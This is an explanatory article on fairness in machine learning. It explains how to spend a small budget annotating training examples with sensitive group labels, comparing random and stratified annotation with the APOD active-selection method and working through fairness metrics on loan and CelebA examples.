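# Choosing which training examples to annotate with sensitive attributes to reduce group bias on a small budget

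## Group bias, missing group labels and a fixed annotation budget

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who will probably default. Group bias is a systematic difference in a classifier's errors or decisions between people who differ in a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Researchers call this characteristic a sensitive attribute, and a person's value for it is their group label. Most methods for reducing group bias need the group labels of the training examples. Many organisations lack these labels and can pay people to label a few hundred examples at most, so they have to choose which examples to annotate.

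The simplest way to choose examples is to draw them at random. An alternative is to train the model, find where it does badly, add group labels there and train it again. This idea comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that usually collects outcome labels, the values the classifier is supposed to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Using it to collect group labels adds a difficulty, because nobody can measure a gap between two groups before knowing who belongs to which.

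Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not solve the problem, because a model can often predict the attribute from other features (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For instance, a postcode may reveal a good deal about race.

### Measuring group bias

In an invented example, a lender tests a classifier on 800 past borrowers (200 women and 600 men) whose repayment records it already has.

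| Classifier's decision | Women who repaid | Women who defaulted | Men who repaid | Men who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 48 | 12 | 360 | 60 |
| Refuse | 32 | 108 | 40 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 400 | 200 |

Each of the four columns of people is a subgroup: all examples that share both a group label and an outcome label. Let $Y=1$ stand for a borrower who repaid and $\hat{Y}=1$ for a decision to approve, and let $A$ be the group label, 0 for women and 1 for men. The true positive rate of group $a$ is the share of its repaying members whom the classifier approves, and the false positive rate is the share of its defaulting members whom the classifier approves:

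$$\text{TPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1), \qquad \text{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=0).$$

For women these are 48/80 = 0.60 and 12/120 = 0.10. For men they are 360/400 = 0.90 and 60/200 = 0.30. The classifier rejects 40% of the women who repaid but only 10% of the men who did. It also approves 30% of the men who defaulted, compared with 10% of the women. Accuracy alone shows little of this disparity, since it is 78% for women and 83% for men.

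Hardt and his co-authors defined two standards that use these rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, measure it as a ratio:

$$\text{EOP} = \frac{\text{TPR}_0}{\text{TPR}_1} = \frac{0.60}{0.90} \approx 0.67,$$

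where 1 means equal treatment. Equalized odds is stricter. It requires the decision to be independent of the group once the outcome is fixed, which for two classes means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equalized odds gap adds up the two differences:

$$\text{EO gap} = |\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1| + |\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1| = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.$$

The absolute values prevent differences in opposite directions from cancelling, which can happen in the version by Wang, Du and colleagues because it is a plain sum of signed differences. If the lender's classifier approved 72 of the 120 defaulting women instead of 12, women's true positive rate would be 0.30 below men's and their false positive rate 0.30 above. The signed sum would be zero, although the classifier would be treating both repaying and defaulting women differently from men.

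Demographic parity ignores the outcome and compares only the shares of positive decisions:

$$\text{DP gap} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)| = |0.30 - 0.70| = 0.40.$$

Demographic parity has the practical advantage that one can compute it without knowing who repaid. Hardt and colleagues object to it on two grounds, both of which they credit to earlier work. First, a classifier can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They note that this can easily happen when there is little training data for one of the groups. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, perfect decisions would approve 40% of the women and 67% of the men, giving a demographic parity gap of 0.27 but an equalized odds gap of zero. One may still prefer demographic parity if one distrusts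 the recorded outcomes, since equal opportunity and equalized odds both treat those records as the truth.

Worst-group accuracy, the yardstick in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{a,y} P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y).$$

The four subgroup accuracies, in the order of the table, are 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70, so the worst-group accuracy is 0.60, for women who repaid. A classifier can have small gaps and still have a very low worst-group accuracy. For example, a classifier that refuses everybody has equalized odds and demographic parity gaps of zero, but its worst-group accuracy is also zero. A small gap is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy.

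Calculating any of these quantities requires the group label of every person counted. Hardt and colleagues assume enough data to estimate the necessary probabilities very accurately, and they ignore sampling error. That assumption does not hold with a small annotation budget. A random sample of 100 of the 800 borrowers would include, on average, about ten women who repaid, so a different decision for one of them would change the estimated true positive rate for women by about ten percentage points.

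### Why the group labels are missing

Group labels are missing partly for legal reasons. US lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex, apart from a list of exceptions, according to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024). Article 4a of the European Union's AI Act allows developers to process data such as ethnic origin for bias correction only exceptionally. Even where collection is lawful, people may decline to answer. US law provides for demographic records in mortgage lending, but Fortune (2024) reported that applicants who apply online can opt out, while those who apply in person or by phone must supply the information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of only 14% for teenagers who share a complete profile on Meta. Adding labels later also costs money, because an organisation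 has to pay experts or contact the people concerned.

Many of the standard corrections still need group labels for at least a representative subset of the data, which real datasets rarely have, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The experiments in *FairSplit* (2026) give some idea of how much the labels matter. On a celebrity photo task, ordinary training left a demographic parity gap of 52.8 percentage points. The fairness method cut it to 21.8 with a tenth of the group labels missing, and to 28.0 with three tenths missing. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, the method did no better than ordinary training, so the improvement came from the labels. A budget of a few hundred annotations is much more restrictive than either condition. Wang, Du and colleagues, for example, worked with group labels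 for less than 3% of each dataset.

### The active learning loop

In pool-based active learning the developer starts with a pool of examples that lack some label and an annotation budget $B$, the number of labels that the developer can afford. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Annotate a few starting examples and train a first model.
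2. Give every example in the pool a score with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how useful its missing label would be.
3. Send the example with the highest score to an annotator and move it from the pool to the annotated set.
4. Retrain the model, and go back to step 2 until the budget is gone.

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the current model finds hardest to predict. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

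$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. A borrower with a predicted repayment probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.95 has about 0.29 bits, so the rule would buy the label of the borrower at 0.5.

This rule is poorly suited to group labels. If the lender already knows whether the borrower repaid, the entropy above measures the model's uncertainty about a known outcome, which may have little to do with the borrower's group. A selection rule for group labels has to use something more closely related to the bias, such as the model's accuracy on the subgroup to which the example probably belongs. APOD (Active Penalization Of Discrimination), the method of Wang, Du and colleagues, does this and obtains one group label per round. Other methods obtain a batch of labels per round, which reduces retraining,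 but later choices in a batch cannot benefit from the labels of earlier ones.

### Four information settings

Researchers have studied such loops under quite different assumptions about which labels are available at the start. The table lists four of these assumptions, each with an everyday example.

| What is known at the start | What the budget buys | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome label of every example | Group labels | A bank has complete repayment records and asks a few hundred customers to state their ethnicity |
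| The group label of every example | Outcome labels | A loan consultancy has customers' demographic details and pays experts to check who paid on time |
| Neither label | Both labels together | A health survey in which each returned questionnaire gives a diagnosis and the respondent's sex |
| Group and outcome labels in a small validation set, and some outcome labels for training | More outcome labels for training | A photo company knows the sex of a small panel of volunteers and pays people to tag other photographs |

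In the main case, the outcome is known and the budget is spent on group labels. This case arises whenever an organisation records outcomes as part of its ordinary work but has never recorded group membership. The classifier can then learn its main task from the whole dataset. Only the part of training that deals with bias is limited to $B$ examples, which is why a budget of a few hundred is worth considering. However, a selection rule that targets a subgroup, such as women who repaid a loan, has to use predicted group labels, because repayment is on record but sex is not.

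Anahideh and colleagues study the reverse situation, where the group is known and the outcome label costs money. A selection rule can then use each candidate's group directly, and the uncertainty is about how the outcome label will change the model. The loan example in the table comes from their work.

In the survey case, neither label is available beforehand. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) addresses this setting and points out that earlier active methods for fairness assume either that the group of every candidate is known before annotation or that there is a group-labelled validation set that does not count against the budget. *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a validation set to estimate whether a new training example would make the model fairer, and then buys its outcome label. This method avoids asking for the group labels of training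 examples for privacy reasons, since every additional label on file could leak.

These differences make it risky to compare published results by budget alone. A study that buys 200 task labels when everyone's group is already known has far more group information than one that buys 200 group labels. A method that relies on a validation set has also used group labels that its budget does not include.

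### The budgeted problem

For the central case, let $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ be the $N$ training examples, each with features $x_i$, a known outcome label $y_i$ and an unknown group label $a_i$. The developer chooses a set $S$ of examples to annotate and then trains a classifier $f_S$ on all of $D$ together with the group labels bought for $S$. Let $G_{\text{pop}}(f)$ be the gap of a classifier $f$ on the whole population, by whichever of the fairness measures the developer has adopted. The problem is

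$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \le B} \; G_{\text{pop}}(f_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy}(f_S) \ge c.$$

The accuracy floor $c$ rules out solutions such as a classifier that refuses everybody. Pang and colleagues handle the floor by rejecting any round of training that lowers validation accuracy by more than a set tolerance, while Wang, Du and colleagues handle it by varying the strength of the fairness penalty and plotting accuracy against the gap.

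The developer can compute the gap on the annotated examples, $G_S(f_S)$, and training can push it close to zero, but the gap across the population (the subscript "pop") may still be large. Suppose the lender annotates 40 borrowers, ten from each subgroup, and trains until the classifier approves nine of the ten repaying women and nine of the ten repaying men. The true positive rates are equal on those 20 people, but they could still differ by 0.30 across all repaying borrowers. Wang, Du and colleagues warn of this result, a classifier that is "fair only on the annotated dataset". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcomes only of the people it accepts. A policy that minimises the disparity among accepted people can mask the disparity in the full population, for instance by accepting people with similar outcomes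 from each group while the full groups still differ.

Active selection makes the problem worse in one respect. Anahideh and colleagues observe that once the loop starts choosing examples deliberately, neither the annotated set nor the remaining pool is a random sample of the population. They therefore measure demographic parity on a copy of the original pool. This works for them because they know everyone's group and demographic parity needs no outcome labels. In the central case, the original pool has outcomes but no group labels, so the gap can't be measured on a copy of it.

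The starting examples belong in $S$ too. A developer with 200 annotations who uses 50 on a random starting set has 150 left to choose actively. A larger starting set gives a better first model to guide the choice but leaves fewer annotations for active selection. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) treats this split as part of the problem and criticises earlier analyses of active learning for leaving the starting labels out of the budget and for generally discarding them when training the final model.

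The minimisation cannot be solved by trying every set, because there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to choose just ten of the 800 borrowers, and evaluating even one set exactly would require the group labels that the developer is trying not to buy. The loop instead makes a sequence of local decisions, each of which may depend on the labels bought so far. In general, nothing guarantees that the resulting set is close to the best one. Random annotation is also a valid way to choose $S$, and it takes almost no effort to carry out. A selection rule should therefore be judged in practice by whether it gives a lower $G_{\text{pop}}(f_S)$ than random annotation with the same $B$ and at similar accuracy.

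## What random annotation yields

Random annotation gives every example in the pool the same chance of being selected, so a subgroup that is rare in the pool will usually be rare among the annotated examples too. Wang and colleagues give this as their main reason for choosing examples actively. How much this rarity matters depends on the size of the smallest subgroup and the fairness measure.

### Expected counts

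CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, is a common test case. The classifier predicts whether the person is blond, and the group label is the person's sex. The table uses the training counts from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last two columns show what 300 annotations would contain on average, first with a random draw and then with a quota of 150 blond and 150 non-blond images.

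| Subgroup | Training images | Share | Expected, random | Expected, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 132.0 | 77.6 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 123.3 | 72.4 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 42.2 | 141.4 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 2.6 | 8.6 |

If a subgroup makes up a share $q$ of a large pool, a random sample of $B$ examples contains $qB$ of its members on average and none with probability of about $(1-q)^B$. For blond men, $q = 0.0085$, so a random sample of 300 images contains about 2.6 of them on average. About 8% of such samples would contain no blond men, and about 27% would contain at most one. Finding 30 blond men this way would require annotating about 3,500 images.

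### The standard error of a gap

The true positive rate here is the share of blond people whom the classifier recognises as blond. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the rates for women and men, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the numbers of annotated blond women and blond men. The estimated gap has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{t_0(1-t_0)}{n_0} + \frac{t_1(1-t_1)}{n_1}}.$$

Each subgroup's term shrinks only with its own count, so a large number of women can't compensate for a small number of men. In the experiments of Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, ordinary training classified only about 40% of the worst CelebA subgroup correctly. Suppose that the rate is 0.40 for blond men and 0.90 for blond women. A random sample with 42 women and three men then gives

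$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.09/42 + 0.24/3} = \sqrt{0.002 + 0.080} \approx 0.29,$$

and the men contribute 97% of the variance. Doubling the number of women lowers the standard error only to 0.28, while three more men would lower it to 0.21. The true gap in this example is 0.50, so a sample of this size can easily miss a very large disparity or exaggerate it.

The formula is unreliable at such small counts because in practice it has to use estimated rates. With three men, the estimated rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the classifier gets all three right or all three wrong, which happens 28% of the time at a true rate of 0.40, the estimated variance for men is zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that a few tiny subgroups can dominate a training penalty that divides by this variance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the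 normal approximation only when there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions both inside and outside the group, and otherwise switches to a Bayesian estimate. Even a valid test rarely detects a gap in a tiny subgroup. In a simulation with a planted gap of 0.15, the test in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120.

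The expected number of labelled examples from the rarest subgroup also limits training. Sohoni and colleagues consider a model that minimises the loss of the worst subgroup using only $m$ randomly drawn, group-labelled examples. They prove that its worst-subgroup loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $q$ is the rarest subgroup's share. The product $qm$ is this expected number, 2.6 for blond men. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) reports that when group labels are few, fairness training can do worse than ordinary training.

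Demographic parity is much less affected because it compares all men with all women. A random sample of 300 contains about 126 men and 174 women. A classifier that predicted every hair colour correctly would have a demographic parity gap of 0.22, which this sample would estimate with a standard error of about 0.035. A developer who cares only about this measure has little reason to use anything more complicated than random annotation on CelebA.

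### Using the known outcome labels

In the central case, the developer already knows who is blond and can set a quota for each of the two outcome classes, then draw at random within each. This is stratified random annotation, an old idea in statistics, where researchers often record cheap variables for everybody and then measure an expensive one on a subsample. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) describes the version in which the chance of selection depends on the outcome.

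Reserving 150 of the 300 annotations for blond images raises the expected number of blond men from 2.6 to 8.6 and lowers the chance of finding none from 8% to about one in 7,000. With nine men and 141 women, the standard error of the true positive rate gap is 0.17, compared with 0.29 before. The number of annotated non-blond images drops from about 255 to 150, which makes the standard error of the false positive rate gap about 30% larger. That increase is tolerable because the sample still includes more than 70 non-blond images of each sex.

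A quota multiplies the expected count of every subgroup in an outcome class by the same factor, which is the quota's share of the budget divided by the natural share of the class. For blond images this is 0.50/0.149, or about 3.4. The factor is below one when the quota's share is smaller than the natural share. In the earlier example of 800 borrowers, 60% repaid, so a sample of 50 repayers and 50 defaulters would contain on average 8.3 women who repaid, compared with ten in a random sample of 100. An even split therefore helps only if the scarce subgroup has the scarcer outcome, and this lender would need to draw more than 60 repayers to improve on random annotation.

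Stratifying by outcome also doesn't change the proportions within each class, so about 94% of the annotated blond examples are still women. To change that, the developer needs some information about sex before annotating, such as a recorded variable that correlates with it or the output of an attribute predictor.

With a stratified sample, the developer can calculate the true positive rate and the false positive rate directly, because each concerns a single outcome class. Demographic parity combines the classes, so each annotated image must be weighted by the number of training images it represents, which is about 162 for a blond image and about 923 for a non-blond one. Without these weights, the perfect classifier's gap would appear to be 0.54 instead of 0.22.

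Balancing training data by outcome can improve a model considerably even without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of a CelebA network on held-out images. Worst-group accuracy was 41.9% with the images in their natural proportions, 73.7% when they were balanced by hair colour and 87.0% when they were balanced by both hair colour and sex. About 70% of the improvement came from balancing by hair colour, an outcome label that a developer in the central case already has. The experiment did not involve buying group labels, so it only suggests how much a quota would help when buying them.

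### The variance-minimising split

Suppose the developer could draw blond women and blond men separately and had $n$ annotations to divide between them. Write $s_a = \sqrt{t_a(1-t_a)}$ for the standard deviation of a single correct-or-incorrect result in group $a$. The task is to minimise

$$\frac{s_0^2}{n_0} + \frac{s_1^2}{n_1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_0 + n_1 = n.$$

An extra annotation in group $a$ reduces the variance by about $s_a^2/n_a^2$. At the best split this reduction must be the same in both groups, since otherwise moving an annotation from one to the other would help. Hence $n_0/s_0 = n_1/s_1$, and

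$$n_a = n\,\frac{s_a}{s_0+s_1}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\min} = \frac{s_0+s_1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) derives this method, called Neyman allocation, for fairness audits. With rates of 0.90 for women and 0.40 for men, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.49, so 150 annotations should go to 57 women and 93 men, which would give a standard error of 0.064.

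An equal split of 75 and 75 gives 0.066, which is almost as good. An equal split always has at most twice the minimum variance. It is optimal when the two true positive rates are equal, which is what fairness training aims for. Most of the improvement over 0.17 therefore comes from finding many more men, and the exact ratio matters little.

Subgroup sizes do not appear in the formula because each group counts once in a gap. They do matter when estimating average accuracy over everybody, where equal allocation can be worse than simple random sampling, according to *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016).

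Neyman allocation requires knowing the standard deviations, which depend on the rates one is trying to estimate. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) therefore treats it as an ideal benchmark rather than a practical method. Singh and colleagues suggest taking approximate rates from earlier data or a small pilot study. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the estimates during sampling, but advises minimum quotas because a method that optimises one average may neglect small or low-variance groups.

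In the central case, a more serious obstacle is that the developer does not know which group a candidate belongs to before annotating it. Finding 93 blond men by annotating random blond images would take about 1,600 annotations. Some published label counts exclude this search. Sohoni and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.8% on CelebA with 32 group-labelled training images from each of the four subgroups, compared with 39.7% for ordinary training. They used only 128 labels for training and another 128 for validation, but they drew the training images from subgroups they already knew. Someone starting without group labels would need about 3,750 random annotations, or 560 if restricted to blond images, to find 32 blond men.

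The developer can still apply the same principle to the two outcome classes, using rough guesses for the error rates and for the share of men in each class. If the false positive rates are 0.06 for women and 0.01 for men, the sum of the variances of the two gaps is smallest when about 256 of the 300 annotations go to blond images, which would yield about 15 blond men. This split is optimised only for measuring the gaps, and the best set for training could be different.

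### Advantages of random annotation

Unlike active methods, random annotation doesn't depend on an early model. Active methods usually start with a small random set, which has the same skew as any other random sample. A set of 50 random CelebA images would contain no blond men about 65% of the time. The first attribute predictor would then have to guess which blond people are men without having seen an example, and its mistakes would affect which images are annotated next.

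Random annotations are also easier to reuse. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), Lowell, Lipton and Wallace let one model choose examples for outcome labelling and then trained a different model on them. With a fifth of a set of movie reviews labelled, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy on randomly chosen reviews but 65.1% on reviews that a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) had selected. In many of their comparisons, though, the second model did about as well as it did with random examples, or slightly better. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that such transfer generally worked reasonably well between pretrained language models but failed in some cases. Both studies concern outcome labels, but the risk seems relevant to group labels too, since a bank may keep its customers' answers much longer than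 any one classifier.

A random sample can be reused to study other attributes. If a bank has asked a random sample of customers about their sex, it can also ask them about their age and get representative data on both. A sample concentrated on women for whom one classifier performed poorly may have an unusual mix of ages. A stratified random sample can also be reused, as long as the analyst accounts for the quotas.

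Finally, random annotation makes unbiased estimates simple. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that a plain average over actively chosen examples is generally a biased estimate of the population average. Reweighting can correct this if every example had some chance of selection. They also found that the bias sometimes helped when training neural networks. Even with random sampling, an unbiased estimate of the gap requires annotations that were not used in training.

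### Stratified random annotation as the baseline

An active method in the central case has access to the outcome labels, so some of its advantage over plain random annotation may come from those labels alone. Suppose a selection rule finds eight blond men with 300 CelebA annotations. That is three times as many as random annotation would find, but slightly fewer than the simple quota would. A comparison with plain random annotation would attribute to the selection rule a gain that the quota achieves without a model. The quota uses the same number of annotations, needs no retraining between rounds and lets the developer send all the examples to annotators at once.

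Evidence also suggests that random choice within a category can be hard to improve on. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied which part of a dataset to keep for training. With 40% of the data kept, random choice within balanced subgroups gave higher worst-group accuracy than plain random choice on seven of ten datasets, including 71.1% compared with 58.9% on CelebA. On the two datasets where the choice within subgroups was varied, taking the hardest examples from each subgroup gave similar or worse results than drawing the same number at random. In *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021), a random sampler that used hidden labels to balance the classes beat every active strategy on an imbalanced image dataset.

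Balanced random sampling can do worse than active selection. On two text-matching tasks with very few positive examples, *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) found that its average precision was more than ten points lower than that of uncertainty sampling, even though it could draw from all the positives. Uncertainty sampling had apparently chosen more informative negatives. An active method for group labels could also find better examples than a quota does, but an experiment can show this only if it gives both methods the same budget and fairness training, and sets the quotas in advance to suit the scarce subgroup.

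## Choosing which subgroup to annotate next

A quota does not change the mix of groups within an outcome class. To change that mix, a developer has to guess who belongs to which group before buying labels, then choose which guessed subgroup to sample. APOD, which Wang and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023, repeats both steps after every annotation.

### The APOD loop

APOD divides a neural network into a body and a head. The body turns each example into an embedding, the vector that represents the example inside the network, and the head turns the embedding into a classification. The body stays fixed once the loop begins, so each round only has to retrain the small head. A second head on the same embedding acts as the attribute predictor, the model that guesses group labels. The full procedure is:

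1. Pretrain the body and the head on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Annotate a starting set of fewer than ten examples with their groups.
3. Fit the attribute predictor to the group labels bought so far, and use it to guess the group of every example in the pool.
4. Retrain the head on all the outcome labels, with a penalty for unequal error rates between the groups in the annotated set.
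5. Select the guessed subgroup on which the classifier is furthest behind, and within it the example farthest from the annotated ones.
6. Ask a person for that example's group label and add the example to the annotated set.
7. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

A developer with a budget of 200 annotations, eight of them used for the starting examples, would go through the loop 192 times. Wang and colleagues save the head after each round and keep the one with the highest sum of accuracy and fairness on a validation set. They also use the attribute predictor's guesses to measure fairness on that set, so the predictor's mistakes can affect the choice of the final model as well as the choice of examples.

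### The selection rule

Since the outcomes are known, guessing each person's group divides the pool into four guessed subgroups. For each one, APOD calculates the share of examples that the classifier gets right:

$$p_a(c) = P(\hat{Y}=c \mid \hat{A}=a, Y=c),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the guessed group. For $c=1$ this is the true positive rate, and for $c=0$ it is one minus the false positive rate. APOD then subtracts the mean of the two groups in the same outcome class,

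$$p^*_a(c) = p_a(c) - \frac{p_0(c)+p_1(c)}{2},$$

and selects the subgroup with the lowest result. The table shows an invented case for a lender.

| Guessed subgroup | Accuracy | Mean of the class | Centred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who repaid | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.010 |
| Men who repaid | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.010 |
| Women who defaulted | 0.95 | 0.875 | +0.075 |
| Men who defaulted | 0.80 | 0.875 | −0.075 |

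A rule based on raw accuracy would select women who repaid, for whom accuracy is 0.60. But that is only 0.02 lower than for men who repaid, because this classifier often misclassifies repayers of either sex. The centred rule selects men who defaulted, for whom accuracy is 0.15 lower than for women who defaulted.

With two groups, the centred value is always half the gap:

$$p^*_0(c) = \frac{p_0(c)-p_1(c)}{2} = -p^*_1(c).$$

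The rule therefore selects the group with the lower accuracy in the outcome class where the gap between groups is larger. The gaps in the two classes make up the equalized odds gap, which is 0.17 here.

Lower accuracy for a group does not necessarily mean that the classifier treats it worse. In the example, the lender wrongly approves 20% of the men who defaulted but only 5% of the women who did, so the rule selects the men who defaulted, even though they benefit from the error. The rule also fits some objectives better than others. A developer who wants to raise worst-group accuracy should prefer raw accuracy, because the 0.60 for women who repaid has to improve. For equal opportunity, it would make sense to apply the rule only to people who repaid.

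Wang and colleagues justify group selection by observing that adding examples to the worst subgroup can improve fairness by giving it more weight in the average loss. A new group label in APOD doesn't quite do this, because the classification loss already includes every example, annotated or not, and the penalty uses an average within each annotated subgroup, so an extra member doesn't increase the subgroup's weight. The more plausible benefit is a better estimate of the subgroup's error rate.

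If so, the rule should depend on how many labels each subgroup already has, but it doesn't. As long as men who defaulted remain furthest behind, it keeps selecting them, even if very few women who defaulted have been annotated. With only two such women annotated, the standard error of the gap would stay above 0.15 no matter how many men the developer annotated. A minimum quota for each guessed subgroup would be a simple safeguard.

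Wang and colleagues found some evidence that group selection helps. On MEPS, a medical survey dataset with race as the sensitive attribute, fairness was considerably worse when they applied the distance rule to the whole pool instead of the selected subgroup. It was also considerably worse when they chose a random example from the selected subgroup instead of using the distance rule. However, they ran this test on only one dataset and did not compare centred with raw accuracy.

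### How wrong guesses distort the choice

The rule can only compare guessed subgroups, and a guessed subgroup may contain many people from the other group. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 993 group-labelled CelebA images, only eight of which showed blond men, and trained an attribute predictor on half of the 993. It classified 96.3% of blond women as women but only 68.7% of blond men as men. At those rates, the guessed subgroup of blond men in the CelebA training set would contain about 953 men and 847 women. Nearly half would be women because even a small error rate among 22,880 blond women produces many mistakes.

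Suppose that the attribute predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Let $t_a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the real members of group $a$ in one outcome class, and let $r_a$ be the share of the guessed subgroup that really belongs to group $a$. Each guessed subgroup is then a mixture, with $p_0 = r_0t_0 + (1-r_0)t_1$ and $p_1 = r_1t_1 + (1-r_1)t_0$. Subtracting gives

$$p_0 - p_1 = (r_0 + r_1 - 1)(t_0 - t_1).$$

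Among blond people, $r$ is 0.98 for women and 0.53 for men, so the measured gap is 51% of the real one. Among non-blond people, $r$ is 0.880 for women and 0.897 for men, so the measured gap is 78% of the real one. A real gap of 0.50 among blond people would therefore appear as 0.26, while a real gap of 0.35 among non-blond people would appear as 0.27, and the rule would select a non-blond subgroup even though the real gap is larger among blond people. If the predictor's guesses are no better than chance, $r_0+r_1=1$ and the measured gap disappears. If they are worse than chance, the gap's sign reverses and the rule selects the wrong group.

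In APOD, the predictor's mistakes may well be related to the classifier's, since both heads use the same embedding. For instance, the predictor might mistake for women the blond men whose hair the classifier most easily recognises as blond. The guessed subgroup of men would then lose its easiest cases, and the measured gap could be too large instead of too small.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a predictor is good enough. The predictor above is right 94.7% of the time, and one that called every blond person a woman would be right 94.3% of the time but would put no one in the guessed subgroup of blond men. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, cite a related finding by Awasthi and co-authors that the most accurate attribute predictor does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate of bias.

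Nam and colleagues also trained two versions of their predictor that learned from its own confident guesses on unlabelled images. One used a single confidence threshold, while the other set a separate threshold for each subgroup, because confidence rises faster for large subgroups and they would otherwise dominate the training. The first two columns of figures are their results, and the last two apply those results to the CelebA training counts, again assuming unrelated mistakes.

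| Training of the attribute predictor | Blond men recognised | Blond women recognised | Men among guessed blond men | Measured gap as share of real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 68.7% | 96.3% | 53% | 51% |
| With own guesses, one threshold | 67.8% | 98.4% | 72% | 70% |
| With own guesses, threshold per subgroup | 75.7% | 92.7% | 39% | 37% |

Nam and colleagues adopted the last version of the predictor, which finds more blond men than the other versions. The middle version looks better for deciding whom to annotate, because a larger share of the people it labels as blond men are blond men. The best predictor for choosing whom to annotate may therefore differ from the best one for training.

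Another option is to ignore uncertain group guesses when computing the subgroup accuracies. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* does something similar in training. It sets a confidence threshold using some of the annotated examples and gives everyone below it a random group label, drawn in the proportions found for their outcome class, which in effect removes them from the fairness constraint. When used for selection, this approach has a drawback because people whose group is easy to guess may not be typical. Kenfack and colleagues found that models trained on people whose group was hard to guess tended to be fairer, even without a fairness constraint, so leaving these people out could make the accuracy gaps look larger than they are.

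### When the chosen person belongs to the other group

At a purity of 53%, about 53 of 100 images drawn at random from the guessed subgroup would show blond men, compared with about six of 100 random blond images. The other 47 annotations would miss their target because the annotator would report a woman. Even a mediocre predictor can therefore be very useful for finding a rare subgroup, although this one had already used more group labels than many budgets allow.

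Purity can also be much lower. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* obtained group labels by clustering explanations of a model's decisions. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels for minority groups were correct. At that rate, four of every five annotations would go to examples outside the intended group.

A miss still adds a correctly labelled example to another subgroup and gives the attribute predictor an example it had misclassified. But Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument for group selection assumes that every new example belongs to the targeted group, so that the number of annotated members grows by one each round.

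Selection also changes the sample the attribute predictor is trained on. Half of the annotated blond people might be men, compared with only about 6% of blond people in the dataset. A predictor trained on such a sample will tend to predict "man" too often, so fewer of the people later selected as men will be men, until enough of these mistakes have been annotated to correct it. Most evidence on attribute predictors comes from samples without this problem. For example, *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) draws its group-labelled examples uniformly at random.

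Each annotation reveals the person's actual group, so a developer can track the hit rate without further annotation and compare it with the targeted group's share in a random sample from the same outcome class. If the hit rate is no higher, the predictor is not helping to find the subgroup, and stratified random annotation is the safer choice.

### The cold start

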